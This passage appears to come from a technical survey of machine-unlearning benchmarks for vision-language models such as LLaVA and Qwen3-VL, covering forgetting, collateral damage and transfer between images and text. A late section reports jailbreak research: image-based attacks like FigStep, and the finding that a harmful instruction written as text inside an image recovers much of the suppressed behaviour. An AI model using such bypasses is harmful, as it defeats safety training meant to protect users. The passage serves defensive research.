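Huo and colleagues' own results on *CLEAR* also depend on the type of question. After gradient ascent, LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained authors' pictures fell only slightly, from 54.0% to 52.4%, but its ROUGE-L score on text questions about those authors halved, from 0.352 to 0.176. When asked to describe a retained author's picture, one model wrote "thought" over and over. Multiple choice requires only that the right option be more probable than the others, so a model can still score well after it has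 lost the ability to write a sentence.

They consider MLLMU-Bench more stable and base most of their analysis on it. But its results vary between research groups, even with the same model, learning rate and batch size. In Huo and colleagues' run, gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B barely changed accuracy on image questions, which fell from 45.8% to 43.2% for the forget set and from 45.2% to 45.0% for the retain set. Accuracy on text questions fell more. In Liu and colleagues' run, scores on fill-in-the-blank questions fell by about a third for both sets. Cai and colleagues' model collapsed when it had 75 people to forget.

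## Tests on knowledge from pretraining

Real deletion requests will usually concern facts that a model learned in pretraining, which benchmarks with invented people don't cover. Unlearning such facts is harder to test, because there is no retain-only model for comparison and outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data contained. Researchers therefore choose real people and things that the model already recognises, make it unlearn some of them, and measure the effect on the rest.

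### MMUBench: one photograph per concept

MMUBench was the first test of this kind on LLaVA. Li, Wei and colleagues built it to evaluate their own method, Single Image Unlearning. They started with 300 candidate concepts, collected at least 50 pictures of each, and dropped every concept that LLaVA failed to name in even one picture. Twenty remained, including Donald Trump, Hello Kitty and the painting style of Van Gogh. Unlearning uses one picture of each concept. The other pictures, with 100 questions per concept, test whether the model still recognises it. The goal is for the model to stop recognising Trump's face, for example, but still know from text who he is.

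After plain gradient ascent, both sizes of LLaVA passed the forgetting test on the training picture every time, but the 13-billion-parameter model passed only 24.7% of the time on new pictures and questions. It had mostly learned to stop naming the man in the training picture. The model was still coherent and averaged 63.2 on eight general benchmarks, about the same as after the other methods, so collapse can't explain the gap between the two pass rates.

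The collapsed 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.0 on the same benchmarks. Adding a KL penalty kept the average at 60.0, but the model passed the forgetting test on new pictures only 33.0% of the time. For nine other concepts, the smaller model's general score was between 0 and 4.1 after plain ascent and between 20.1 and 30.8 with the KL penalty. But when Li, Wei and colleagues unlearned all 20 concepts together, over 120 steps instead of 6, both versions scored zero.

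With the KL penalty, the model could also still answer questions that required recognising the face. It named Turnberry when asked which Scottish golf course the man in the picture owned, and the Space Force when asked which branch of the military he had established in 2019. It answered 38% of such indirect questions correctly, compared with 16% after Single Image Unlearning. It also sometimes gave Trump's name when asked in Chinese. Ascent had made one English answer less likely but had not removed the link from the face to the facts.

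MMUBench does not test recognition of people close to the target, and one example suggests that such a test would need care. After Single Image Unlearning, the model misnamed both Trump and his wife in a family photograph but recognised her when she was pictured alone. In the family photograph, it may have been inferring her identity from his. *AUVIC* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests these situations separately, using single portraits of the target and of other celebrities, and group photographs with and without the target.

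### PULSE: pretrained people against invented ones

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, compared unlearning of fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in LLaVA-1.5-13B. For fine-tuned knowledge, they taught the model 100 invented people from MLLMU-Bench and had it unlearn 50. For pretrained knowledge, they took 45 celebrities from the same benchmark whom the model already knew well and had it unlearn 20. They used plain gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO.

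All three methods lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten, whether they were invented or celebrities, and accuracy on the retained people also fell markedly. After unlearning invented people, the model lost at most about 10% of its score on MMBench, a general test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts. It lost more than 90% after unlearning celebrities, although there were fewer of them. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining ties a real person to many other people and things, which makes it difficult to remove that person alone.

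A loss of over 90% amounts to collapse, and several things besides entanglement could have caused it. Kawakami and colleagues specify LoRA for the experiments with invented people but not for the one with celebrities, so the celebrity experiment may have changed many more weights. The runs may also have differed in length. Stopping each run at the same level of forgetting before measuring the damage would make the comparison fairer.

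Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much the choice of trained weights can matter by comparing plain ascent on both the projector and the language model with plain ascent on the language model alone. The scores are percentages consistent with the 250 questions per category in the test with 50 invented people.

| Trained parts | Forget set: image questions | Forget set: text questions | Retain set: image questions | Retain set: text questions | MMBench |
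|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Projector and language model | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 71.1 |
| Language model only | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 48.8 |

Freezing the projector raised the MMBench loss from 5% to 35%. Kawakami and colleagues propose that a trainable projector lets the model forget easily by breaking the connection between a face and the facts about that person, while a frozen one forces more disruptive changes to the language model. However, performance on image questions about the retained people fell more when the projector was trainable, which complicates this account. General visual skill and knowledge of similar people need separate tests, because freezing the projector affected them in opposite ways.

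Accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people fell less than accuracy on image questions, so Kawakami and colleagues doubted that the model had lost the information. But when the projector was trained, accuracy on text questions fell further for the retained people than for the forgotten ones. The effect of gradient ascent on text knowledge was therefore not specific to the people it targeted.

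### When deletions come one after another

A company that receives deletion requests every month would have to apply unlearning to a model it has already altered. Kawakami and colleagues simulated this by splitting their 50 invented people into five groups of ten and unlearning one group at a time. By the fifth run, the model had lost almost all its accuracy on the retained people and on MMBench. Unlearning the same number of people in one run had lowered the MMBench score by at most about a tenth.

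The logistic-regression analysis in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* predicts extra damage of this kind. Five runs may also add up to more training than one.

In *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided the forget set of MLLMU-Bench into five successive deletion requests. Accuracy on image questions about retained people and celebrities fell more gradually than in the experiments above, and information deleted earlier mostly stayed deleted. After MANU, which prunes selected neurons, knowledge of retained people declined sharply from the second request and knowledge of celebrities only from the fifth. After MMUNLEARNER, which updates only selected weights, it was the other way round. Testing only one of these groups would have missed the early damage from one of the methods.

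Five requests may be too few to expose every problem. The same research group built a benchmark with 100 successive requests, each covering seven people (Wang, Mei and colleagues, *ICU-Bench*, 2026). It uses images of invented medical reports and labour contracts. The main test hides the private fields and checks whether the model can still supply them, because otherwise the model could read a salary straight off a contract. Over the long sequence, some forgotten information became accessible again, models lost some of their knowledge of retained people, and some methods scored low on the forget set only by breaking the model. A separate fluency score helps to identify broken models, since it approaches zero when the output turns into repeated characters.

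These sequences all concern fine-tuned facts. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) instead tests successive deletions of pretrained knowledge, using 127 real entities that range from animals and buildings to films and public figures. It divides the entities into four deletion requests and covers two sizes of LLaVA-1.6 and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. Under plain gradient ascent, the forgetting score for the first request fell from 0.38 to 0.01 by the end of the later requests.

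That decline does not mean the forgotten facts came back. GPT-4o gives each response a score from 0 to 2 for a well-formed refusal to answer, so correct answers, wrong answers and nonsense all earn zero. Gradient ascent never trains a model to refuse, and a model that drifted from occasional refusals into gibberish would show the same decline.

Li, Chi and colleagues attribute the cumulative damage to a loss of alignment between the vision components and the language model. They report that the model collapsed even when they restricted unlearning to only one of the two. But a badly damaged language model would fail at image questions even with its connection to the vision components intact, so the collapse alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

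The paper's own method trains a separate set of LoRA matrices for each unlearning request and attaches them only when another model detects a forgotten entity in the question. Because the original weights never change, damage can't accumulate, but the information also stays in them. Anyone who has those weights can run the model without the LoRA matrices.

### GEMMU: ascent does not distinguish its targets

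Chew and colleagues' GEMMU benchmark provides the most detailed measurements of pretrained knowledge. It covers 139 concepts, including real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept is in either the forget set or the retain set, and the benchmark splits its examples between training and testing in a ratio of 5 to 10. The test examples use new images and reworded questions about the same facts. Questions either show the concept in an image or name it in text. Both kinds come in multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer formats, and GEMMU uses ROUGE-L to score the free answers.

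Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B and tuned the settings for each method separately. The table gives test scores for LLaVA.

| Test | Forget: before | Forget: gradient ascent | Forget: gradient difference | Retain: before | Retain: gradient ascent | Retain: gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, image | 74.86 | 64.76 | 4.33 | 72.29 | 60.97 | 48.49 |
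| Multiple choice, text | 79.89 | 65.87 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 66.37 | 69.29 |
| Blanks, image | 51.59 | 20.79 | 2.55 | 40.38 | 18.97 | 54.61 |
| Blanks, text | 70.92 | 39.06 | 0.00 | 65.79 | 44.93 | 87.52 |
| Free answers, image | 15.77 | 7.70 | 3.20 | 13.26 | 6.95 | 34.18 |
| Free answers, text | 70.47 | 19.28 | 0.00 | 68.81 | 19.45 | 81.50 |

Plain gradient ascent damaged the knowledge it was meant to preserve about as much as the knowledge it was meant to remove. On multiple-choice image questions, the model's score fell by 10 points on the forget concepts and 11 on the retain concepts. Averaged over all six tests, the forget score fell from 60.6 to 36.2 and the retain score from 56.8 to 36.3. The damage was greatest in free answers to text questions, where the retain score fell from 68.81 to 19.45. Some of that drop may reflect changes in phrasing rather than lost knowledge, but the model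 also filled in about a third fewer blanks correctly.

These results use the most favourable setting in the search. For plain ascent on LLaVA, that was a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the lowest of the four options. The selected rate for gradient difference was 50 times higher. That method can use a higher rate because it also trains on the retain concepts during unlearning.

Plain gradient ascent was no more selective on Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model that scored higher before unlearning. The model's average score fell from 73.0 to 36.5 on the forget concepts and from 71.5 to 35.9 on the retain concepts. On the retain concepts, its score for free-form answers to text questions fell from 59.23 to 12.41.

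Chew and colleagues rank the methods by the average retain score minus the average forget score. On both models, plain ascent came eighth and NPO ninth. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL, behind SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and match them on the retain set. Newer methods that had beaten gradient difference on earlier benchmarks did worse than it here.

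### Why some retain scores rose

LLaVA scored higher on several retain tests after unlearning with gradient difference than before. On fill-in-the-blank text questions, its score rose from 65.79 to 87.52. Forgetting fruits and landmarks can't have taught the model anything about the retained concepts, so the improvement must come from the other half of the method, ordinary training on the retain set.

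The test examples have new pictures and wordings, but they ask for the same facts about the same concepts as the training examples. If a model learns a cathedral's completion date during unlearning, it can use that date in the test. It can also pick up the expected style of answer, which raises ROUGE-L even if it learns no new facts. Free answers to image questions started at only 13.26, which left plenty of room for such gains. "I don't know" training, which also includes retained examples, raised the score for fill-in-the-blank image questions from 40.38 to 87.80.

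The gains therefore obscure some of the damage. On multiple-choice image questions about retain concepts, gradient difference lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 72.29 to 48.49, more than twice the drop under plain ascent. On Qwen3-VL, which had less to learn from the rehearsal, the average retain score fell from 71.5 to 61.2. GEMMU tests with new images and wordings, but every person and landmark it tests appears in at least one of the two training sets. It therefore can't measure whether gradient difference protects knowledge that was not rehearsed.

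The forget scores are also a problem because they are far below chance. Guessing among the four multiple-choice options would give about 25%, but after unlearning with gradient difference, LLaVA got 4.33% on image questions and 0% on text questions. Either it was avoiding the correct option or it had stopped giving usable answers about these concepts.

### Image questions and text questions

If unlearning lowers scores only on image questions, the model may have lost the connection between a face and a name while keeping all its other knowledge about the person. Chew and colleagues call this association removal. If scores on text questions fall too, they call the result concept removal. The table gives the change in score relative to the starting model, averaged over the three question types. The forget columns give their figures, and the retain columns were calculated the same way from their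 published scores.

| Model | Method | Forget: image | Forget: text | Retain: image | Retain: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | gradient ascent | −34.4% | −43.9% | −31.0% | −39.1% |
| | gradient difference | −92.9% | −100.0% | +9.0% | +11.0% |
| | KL minimisation | −45.0% | −71.3% | −0.7% | +2.8% |
| | NPO | −16.4% | −34.2% | −11.2% | −29.0% |
| | RMU | −95.3% | −12.8% | −6.1% | −12.0% |
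| Qwen3-VL-8B | gradient ascent | −50.3% | −49.6% | −52.5% | −47.1% |
| | gradient difference | −93.3% | −86.1% | −18.4% | −10.7% |
| | KL minimisation | −2.4% | −3.1% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| | NPO | −56.1% | −46.2% | −57.6% | −46.1% |
| | RMU | −96.2% | −1.9% | −4.6% | −1.5% |

RMU is the clearest case of association removal. It pushes the model's internal activations for forget examples towards a random direction. After RMU, Qwen3-VL correctly answered 2.48% of multiple-choice image questions about the forget concepts but 83.91% of the text questions.

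Chew and colleagues classify plain ascent as a method that removes whole concepts, because scores fall on both image and text questions. The results for retain concepts cast doubt on that classification. On LLaVA, scores for retain concepts fell 31% on image questions and 39% on text questions, nearly as much as for forget concepts. On Qwen3-VL, scores on image questions about retain concepts fell slightly more. A general decline in the ability to answer questions would produce the same pattern, even if no particular concept had been removed.

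On LLaVA, plain ascent, KL minimisation and NPO all reduced performance more on text questions than on image questions. In the PULSE experiment, which used a larger LLaVA, plain ascent reduced performance more on image questions. The two experiments differ in model, in the source of the knowledge and possibly in which weights changed, so they do not establish that either kind of question is generally more resistant to unlearning.

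### New images of the same subject

GEMMU's separate test examples also show how much unlearning depends on the particular pictures used. In a representative run, the forget score was much lower on the training examples than on the test examples, while the retain score was higher. Measuring only the training examples would have overestimated both the forgetting and the retention.

With the same data and settings, the gap was substantially larger when the training questions came with images than when they were text only. A plausible reason is that a name is nearly the same string every time, whereas photographs of Tokyo Tower differ in angle, light and background. Updates that make an answer less likely for five photographs may not carry over to a sixth. In an extreme case from MMUBench, with a single training picture, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA passed every test on that picture but only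 a quarter of the tests on new ones.

The new pictures are the ones that matter for a privacy request, because a person who asks a company to make its model forget their face will be photographed again.

### Pretrained facts fade more slowly

To compare pretrained with fine-tuned knowledge, Chew and colleagues matched real people with the invented authors from *CLEAR*, and real landmarks with invented ones such as the "Scarlet Whispers Abbey". They taught the models the invented concepts by fine-tuning, then unlearned the real and invented concepts with identical settings. Under NPO, scores on image questions about the invented concepts dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while scores for the real concepts declined much more slowly, on both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. Averaged over eight methods, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Some of those methods remove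 hardly any knowledge and others destroy the model, which leaves less room for a difference.

A likely reason is that real people and landmarks appeared many times in the pretraining data, in many wordings and with many connections to other facts, while the model learned the invented ones from a handful of examples. Recency probably doesn't explain it, since in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* the most recently learned material was generally the slowest to be forgotten.

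In tests on text-only models, *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that basic unlearning methods worked better on facts learned in fine-tuning, while knowledge editing, which rewrites specific facts in the weights, worked better on those learned in pretraining. The two kinds of fact came from different datasets, however, so differences in the questions may explain part of this result.

GEMMU compares how quickly models forget. Slower forgetting is not more harmful in itself, but damage to other knowledge grows if developers respond by training longer or raising the learning rate. This explanation would fit the collapse in PULSE. The stronger claim, that removing pretrained facts must do more damage to other knowledge even at the best setting, depends on Proposition 1 and its assumptions.

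### The learning rate can decide the winner

Many earlier benchmarks ran every method with the same settings, which Chew and colleagues show can be misleading. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL minimisation seemed to have no effect, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. "I don't know" training was just as sensitive to the learning rate on Qwen3-VL. For fruits, only the highest of the four learning rates worked, and the other three left the forget score almost unchanged after eight passes.

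Across the search on LLaVA, many settings damaged the retain concepts about as much as the forget concepts. The best methods avoided this only after tuning, so a poor result for one of them on another benchmark may be weak evidence against the method. Plain ascent is different because no setting in the search made it selective.

KL minimisation worked on LLaVA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but barely changed Qwen3-VL. The search for Qwen3-VL selected 2 × 10⁻⁵, the highest rate it included, so a higher rate might have worked. KL minimisation still ranked above plain ascent on Qwen3-VL, although it made the model forget almost nothing, because the ranking uses the difference between two averages and a method that barely changes the model loses little on that measure.

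Chew and colleagues also used the training examples to choose the settings and when to stop each run, because five images per concept were too few to set some aside for tuning. This kept the test data out of the selection, but it favours settings that suppress those five images, and those settings may not work best on new images. They ran each configuration with only one random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

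GEMMU used LoRA for all training, both to teach the invented concepts and to unlearn. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that training every weight might give different results, but they lacked the resources to do so. The use of LoRA matters most for the comparison between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. LoRA stored the invented facts in small added matrices, and unlearning then adjusted matrices of the same kind. The real facts were in the original weights, which did not change.

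## Experiments that vary the modality: text-only against image-and-text unlearning

To test whether pictures affect unlearning, an experiment has to present the same facts in two ways, with the subject either named in words or shown in a picture, and then test each unlearned model on both kinds of question. Over whole training runs, forgetting usually transfers better in one direction than the other. By the gradient argument, it should transfer equally well in both directions, at least over the first small steps. A small ascent step on a text question should raise the loss on the matching image question exactly as much as a step on the image question raises the loss on the text question, because both increases depend on the same inner product of the two gradients.

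### UNLINK-VL: the same facts by name and by picture

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced UNLINK-VL, a benchmark of 250 real people, landmarks, films, countries and other subjects that models know from pretraining. It includes only subjects that two model families, Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, recognised both by name and from a picture. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact has a text question, such as "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?", and an image question that asks the same thing about "the person in the image".

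Each model family has 13,173 unlearning examples, which are passages that state the facts. In the version with pictures, a phrase such as "the person in the picture" replaces the name, so ascent lowers the probability of facts such as the birthplace without acting on the name. Each subject has one picture for unlearning and a different one for testing, so the test does not count forgetting that applies only to the training picture. The retain set has 20,351 questions about 500 related subjects, and plain ascent does not train on these questions.

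The table gives accuracy before and after plain gradient ascent on all the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Unlearned with | Tested with | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | text questions | 85.1 → 55.1 | 82.3 → 63.2 |
| Text only | image questions | 82.6 → 74.2 | 80.8 → 63.8 |
| Pictures | image questions | 82.6 → 52.4 | 80.8 → 61.5 |
| Pictures | text questions | 85.1 → 66.8 | 82.3 → 65.0 |

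Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set by about 30 points when the questions were in the same modality as the unlearning data, and by less when they were not. Text-only ascent lowered accuracy on image questions by 8.4 points, 28% of its effect on text questions, while image-and-text ascent lowered accuracy on text questions by 18.3 points, 61% of its effect on image questions.

In one example, when the question named Taylor Swift, the model that had unlearned from text answered that it was not sure where she was born. When the question showed her picture instead, it answered "Reading, Pennsylvania", which is next to the correct answer, West Reading. Testing this model only with text questions would have greatly overestimated how much it had forgotten.

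The first-order formula can't produce this asymmetry if both runs used the same step size. The cause could be the accumulated effect of many steps, the optimiser's rescaling of each weight's update, or the uneven relation between loss and accuracy. Another possibility is that the model answers an image question by identifying the person in the picture and then recalling the fact much as it would from the name. Ascent with pictures would then disturb a stage of recall that text questions also use, while text-only ascent might mostly disturb how the model reads the name, which image questions don't require. UNLINK-VL records only the answers, so it can't confirm this.

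If training all the weights included the image encoder, ascent with pictures could also have changed weights that text questions never use. That would have weakened its transfer to text questions, yet transfer was stronger in this direction than from text to pictures.

### Damage crosses over more readily than forgetting

The retain scores show almost no such asymmetry. Text-only ascent lowered scores on questions about retained subjects by 19.1 points for text questions and 17.0 points for image questions. Ascent with pictures lowered them by 19.3 points for image questions and 17.3 points for text questions. In both cases, the drop in the other modality was about 90% as large as the drop in the modality used for unlearning. The choice of modality therefore had little effect on how much other knowledge the model lost, although it strongly affected what the model forgot.

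Each cell in the next table gives the points lost on the forget set, then the points lost on the retain set. DPO (direct preference optimisation) here trains the model to prefer a false passage about the subject to the true one. Refusal training teaches it to answer with phrases such as "I don't know".

| Model and method | Text only, text questions | Text only, image questions | Pictures, image questions | Pictures, text questions |
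|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, all weights: gradient ascent | 30.0 / 19.1 | 8.4 / 17.0 | 30.2 / 19.3 | 18.3 / 17.3 |
| 8B, all weights: NPO | 35.3 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 11.9 | 37.4 / 14.7 | 22.2 / 12.5 |
| 8B, all weights: DPO | 26.2 / 10.7 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 26.6 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 8.5 |
| 8B, all weights: refusal training | 32.2 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 9.1 | 33.8 / 10.9 | 20.8 / 9.9 |
| 8B, LoRA: gradient ascent | 17.9 / 10.9 | 3.6 / 8.0 | 17.3 / 10.2 | 11.6 / 8.6 |
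| 32B, LoRA: gradient ascent | 16.8 / 11.5 | 3.6 / 8.8 | 16.6 / 11.0 | 10.8 / 9.2 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning with pictures stays effective on text questions, but this is doubtful for plain gradient ascent on all the weights. With that method, accuracy on text questions fell by 18.3 points for the forgotten subjects and 17.3 for the retained ones, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting could be general damage. The other three methods did transfer selectively from pictures to text, lowering accuracy by 8 to 11 points more for the forgotten subjects than for the retained ones.

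When text-only unlearning updated all the weights, no method selectively lowered accuracy on image questions about the target subjects. NPO, DPO and refusal training lowered accuracy about equally for target and retained subjects, and plain gradient ascent lowered it twice as much for retained subjects as for target subjects. This is hard to explain, because image questions about the target subjects should have more in common with the training passages. A misprint is unlikely, since the same pattern appears with LoRA and with the larger model. The two sets of questions cover different subjects and facts, so the retained facts may have been easier to remove.

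Ascent also produced less forgetting than NPO and preserved less of the retain set in all four combinations of training and testing. However, the retained subjects are related to the forgotten ones, so the retain-set figures may overstate the harm to unrelated facts.

Two further sets of questions tested how far the forgetting extended. Text-only ascent lowered accuracy by 30.0 points on the original text questions and by 22.5 on reworded versions. Two-step questions combine a fact about the target with a fact about something else, for example by asking which state contains a person's birthplace. Accuracy on these fell by 12.9 points, or 19% of its starting value, compared with 23% for the retain set. General damage could therefore account for the whole decline on two-step questions. When the questions included pictures, text-only ascent lowered accuracy by only 6.9 points on the reworded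 versions and 4.1 on the two-step ones.

None of these runs collapsed, although each made about 2,500 updates (three passes over 13,173 passages, with 16 passages per update), more than the *CLEAR* run that ruined LLaVA. Much of the difference is probably because Liu, Chen and colleagues selected a learning rate for each method and model, which the *CLEAR* experiments did not do.

### LoRA, a larger model and general benchmarks

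LoRA weakened the effect of ascent on both the forget and retain sets, but the transfer was still lopsided. On text questions after text-only ascent, LoRA reduced the drop on the forget set from 30.0 to 17.9 points and the drop on the retain set from 19.1 to 10.9. Both drops shrank by about 40%, so LoRA reduced the amount of change without making it noticeably more selective.

Increasing the model size from 8 to 32 billion parameters changed the results little. The larger model scored higher on the retain set both before and after unlearning, but it lost a slightly larger share of its retained knowledge and unlearned slightly less of the target knowledge. Text-only ascent with LoRA again lowered accuracy on image questions about the targets by only 3.6 points.

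Liu, Chen and colleagues also put the 8-billion-parameter LoRA models through ten general benchmarks. These are the scores most relevant to ascent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | Text-only ascent | Ascent with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | school science questions | 74.27 | 68.52 | 68.47 |
| MathVista | mathematics with pictures | 78.9 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| MathVision | mathematics with pictures | 49.01 | 53.29 | 48.68 |
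| SEED | general picture questions | 67.24 | 64.78 | 66.01 |
| OCRBench | reading text in pictures | 90.9 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| POPE | whether an object is present | 88.44 | 88.05 | 88.04 |

Most scores barely changed. The rise in MathVision after text-only ascent is probably chance, because the scores are consistent with a test of only 304 questions, where a four-point change is unremarkable. ScienceQA, however, fell by the same amount, nearly six points, after both kinds of ascent. It depends more on recalled facts than OCRBench, which tests reading, or POPE, which tests spotting objects. The models kept their scores on those two tests but lost 8 to 11 points on questions about real people and places, so the flat scores are weak evidence that unlearning spared other knowledge.

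### The same comparison with invented people

An earlier comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B found different results. Liu, Dou and colleagues used gradient ascent to have the model unlearn 25 invented people from MLLMU-Bench, once with photos and text and once with text alone. They published the results as charts, so only the direction of each difference is clear.

On multiple-choice questions, gradient ascent with photos caused more forgetting on image questions, while text-only ascent caused more on text questions. Ascent with photos also lowered accuracy on text questions somewhat, which agrees with UNLINK-VL.

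Text-only ascent made the model forget more than image-and-text ascent did on written answers and fill-in-the-blank questions, whether or not the question included a photo. But it also made the model's written answers about retained people and celebrities worse. Liu, Dou and colleagues add that the model collapsed faster under text-only ascent despite careful tuning, and that NPO and KL minimisation showed the same tendency. They attribute this to the central role of text in the model's decisions, but acknowledge that they have not found the cause.

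Applying either kind of unlearning more strongly would also increase both forgetting and damage. But that can't explain the multiple-choice results, where the better method depended on the type of question.

*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether forgetting is consistent across modalities. It covers 500 invented and 153 real people and asks about every fact both with and without a picture. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only unlearning again worked best on text questions, and unlearning with pictures worked best on image questions. Mixing the two improved results on both kinds of question, but extreme ratios between their weights made training unstable. Unlike the MLLMU-Bench charts, the paper's summary shows no advantage for text-only unlearning on image questions.

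In a third comparison, from *CLEAR*, Dontsov and colleagues had LLaVA unlearn 20 invented authors using their text, their pictures or both. Each cell gives the retain score, then the forget score.

| Method | Text only | Pictures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.37 |
| KL minimisation | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.27 |
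| NPO | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| LLMU | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.48 / 0.33 |

Before unlearning, the two scores were 0.51 and 0.35.

Ascent destroyed the retain score in every case, so that score cannot show which modality did more harm. The only visible difference is in the score for real faces and everyday questions, which fell from 0.48 to 0.34 after text-only ascent and to 0.29 in the other two runs. Ascent also reduced the retain scores of the text-only Llama 2 and Mistral models to zero, so collapse does not require images. On Llama 2, it lowered the score for real-world knowledge from 0.47 to 0.25. Gradient difference did somewhat better, halving Llama 2's retain score from 0.26 to 0.13, but it left Mistral's at only 0.01.

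NPO and KL minimisation are more informative, and both did more damage with pictures than with text, the opposite of the tendency in MLLMU-Bench. The two runs were about equally long, with roughly 400 examples each, so length can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the tests. *CLEAR* calculates at least two of the three parts of each score from tasks with pictures, so it mostly measures how text-only unlearning transfers to image questions. NPO's forget score fell less after text-only unlearning (to 0.29) than after unlearning with pictures (to 0.24), as expected from the UNLINK-VL results.

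The last column is unreliable because it conflicts with the benchmark's main results for gradient difference, KL minimisation and also NPO, whose retain score there is 0.14 instead of 0.00. Dontsov and colleagues rely on this column to conclude that unlearning both modalities together works better than unlearning one. The results for "I don't know" training support that conclusion slightly, with forget scores of 0.39 for text, 0.35 for pictures and 0.33 for both. For gradient ascent and its close relatives, the table doesn't show whether unlearning both works better.

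### Harmful content: the case for text alone

The strongest argument for text-only unlearning comes from safety research. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that all harmful output must pass through the language model, whether or not the request contains a picture, so unlearning harmful replies there should also protect against dangerous pictures. Text-only unlearning would also spare developers from collecting harmful image-and-text examples for each new kind of input.

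They trained only the language model, using a loss that combines gradient ascent on harmful replies at half weight, ordinary training towards a refusal such as "I cannot assist with this", and a KL penalty on harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by the safety classifier LlamaGuard. FigStep and JailbreakV are collections of harmful requests with images.

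| Training | Text requests | Manipulated pictures with harmless text | Other image-and-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Refusal training, FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Refusal training, JailbreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that text-only unlearning did better than unlearning with pictures against every attack and took about one-sixth of the computing time. On the newer LLaVA-1.6, text-only unlearning lowered the success rate of attacks using manipulated pictures from 54.9% to 2.1%. They conclude that adding pictures brings no benefit.

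The first of these results is convincing, since text-only training clearly protected against attacks with pictures. The comparison with image-and-text unlearning is much weaker, because the two runs used different collections of harmful requests. The last two rows both use pictures and the same training method, but switching from FigStep to JailbreakV cut the success rate of attacks with manipulated pictures from 61.1% to 7.9%, about the same level as text-only unlearning, so FigStep may just be a poor training set.

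Dontsov and colleagues object that the experiment tested safety training, which suppresses harmful output, rather than the removal of particular knowledge. They warn that confusing the two could make unlearning look more effective than it is. Their own results support the objection more directly than they point out. LLMU, in the last row of the *CLEAR* table, combines nearly the same three losses, with "I don't know" in place of the refusal. The experiment's version blocked harmful pictures, but text-only unlearning with LLMU did not remove private facts from answers to questions with pictures, where the forget score rose from 0.35 to 0.40.

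Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used the same loss as Chakraborty and colleagues but tested transfer in both directions. On LLaVA-1.5, harmful pictures had a success rate of 0.4% after text-only unlearning, while harmful text had a success rate of 13.9% after unlearning with pictures. Unlearning harmful content therefore transfers better from text to pictures than from pictures to text, whereas UNLINK-VL found the reverse for facts.

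However, Balaji and colleagues recovered 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour across three models by writing the harmful instruction as words inside an image. They suggest that ascent-based unlearning mostly changes when a model refuses, and that the harmful knowledge remains.

In UNLINK-VL, text-only refusal training lowered accuracy on the targets by 32.2 points on text questions but only 10.0 on image questions. This is evidence against the idea that text-only safety training transfers well simply because it teaches refusal, a single response that fits every harmful request. A more likely explanation is that a model can recognize a dangerous request in either form, but has no reason to refuse a question about the birthplace of someone in a photo until it has connected the face with the name of a target.

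### Whether the way a model learned a fact decides the outcome

These conflicting results may also depend on whether the model learned the knowledge from images or from text. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by controlling how a model learned each fact. They invented 100 people and created 100 images and 100 written descriptions of each person's appearance. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small, openly published model, to name each person from the images, and another to do so from the descriptions. The text questions therefore describe a person and ask for the name, whereas those in UNLINK-VL give the name and ask for a fact.

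Learning transferred only partly between text and pictures, and it transferred better from pictures to text. In one set of runs, models that had learned from descriptions could name almost everyone from a new description but only about 35% of people from a picture. Models that had learned from pictures could name 62–68% from a description. Larger models scored higher in both modalities, but the gap remained.

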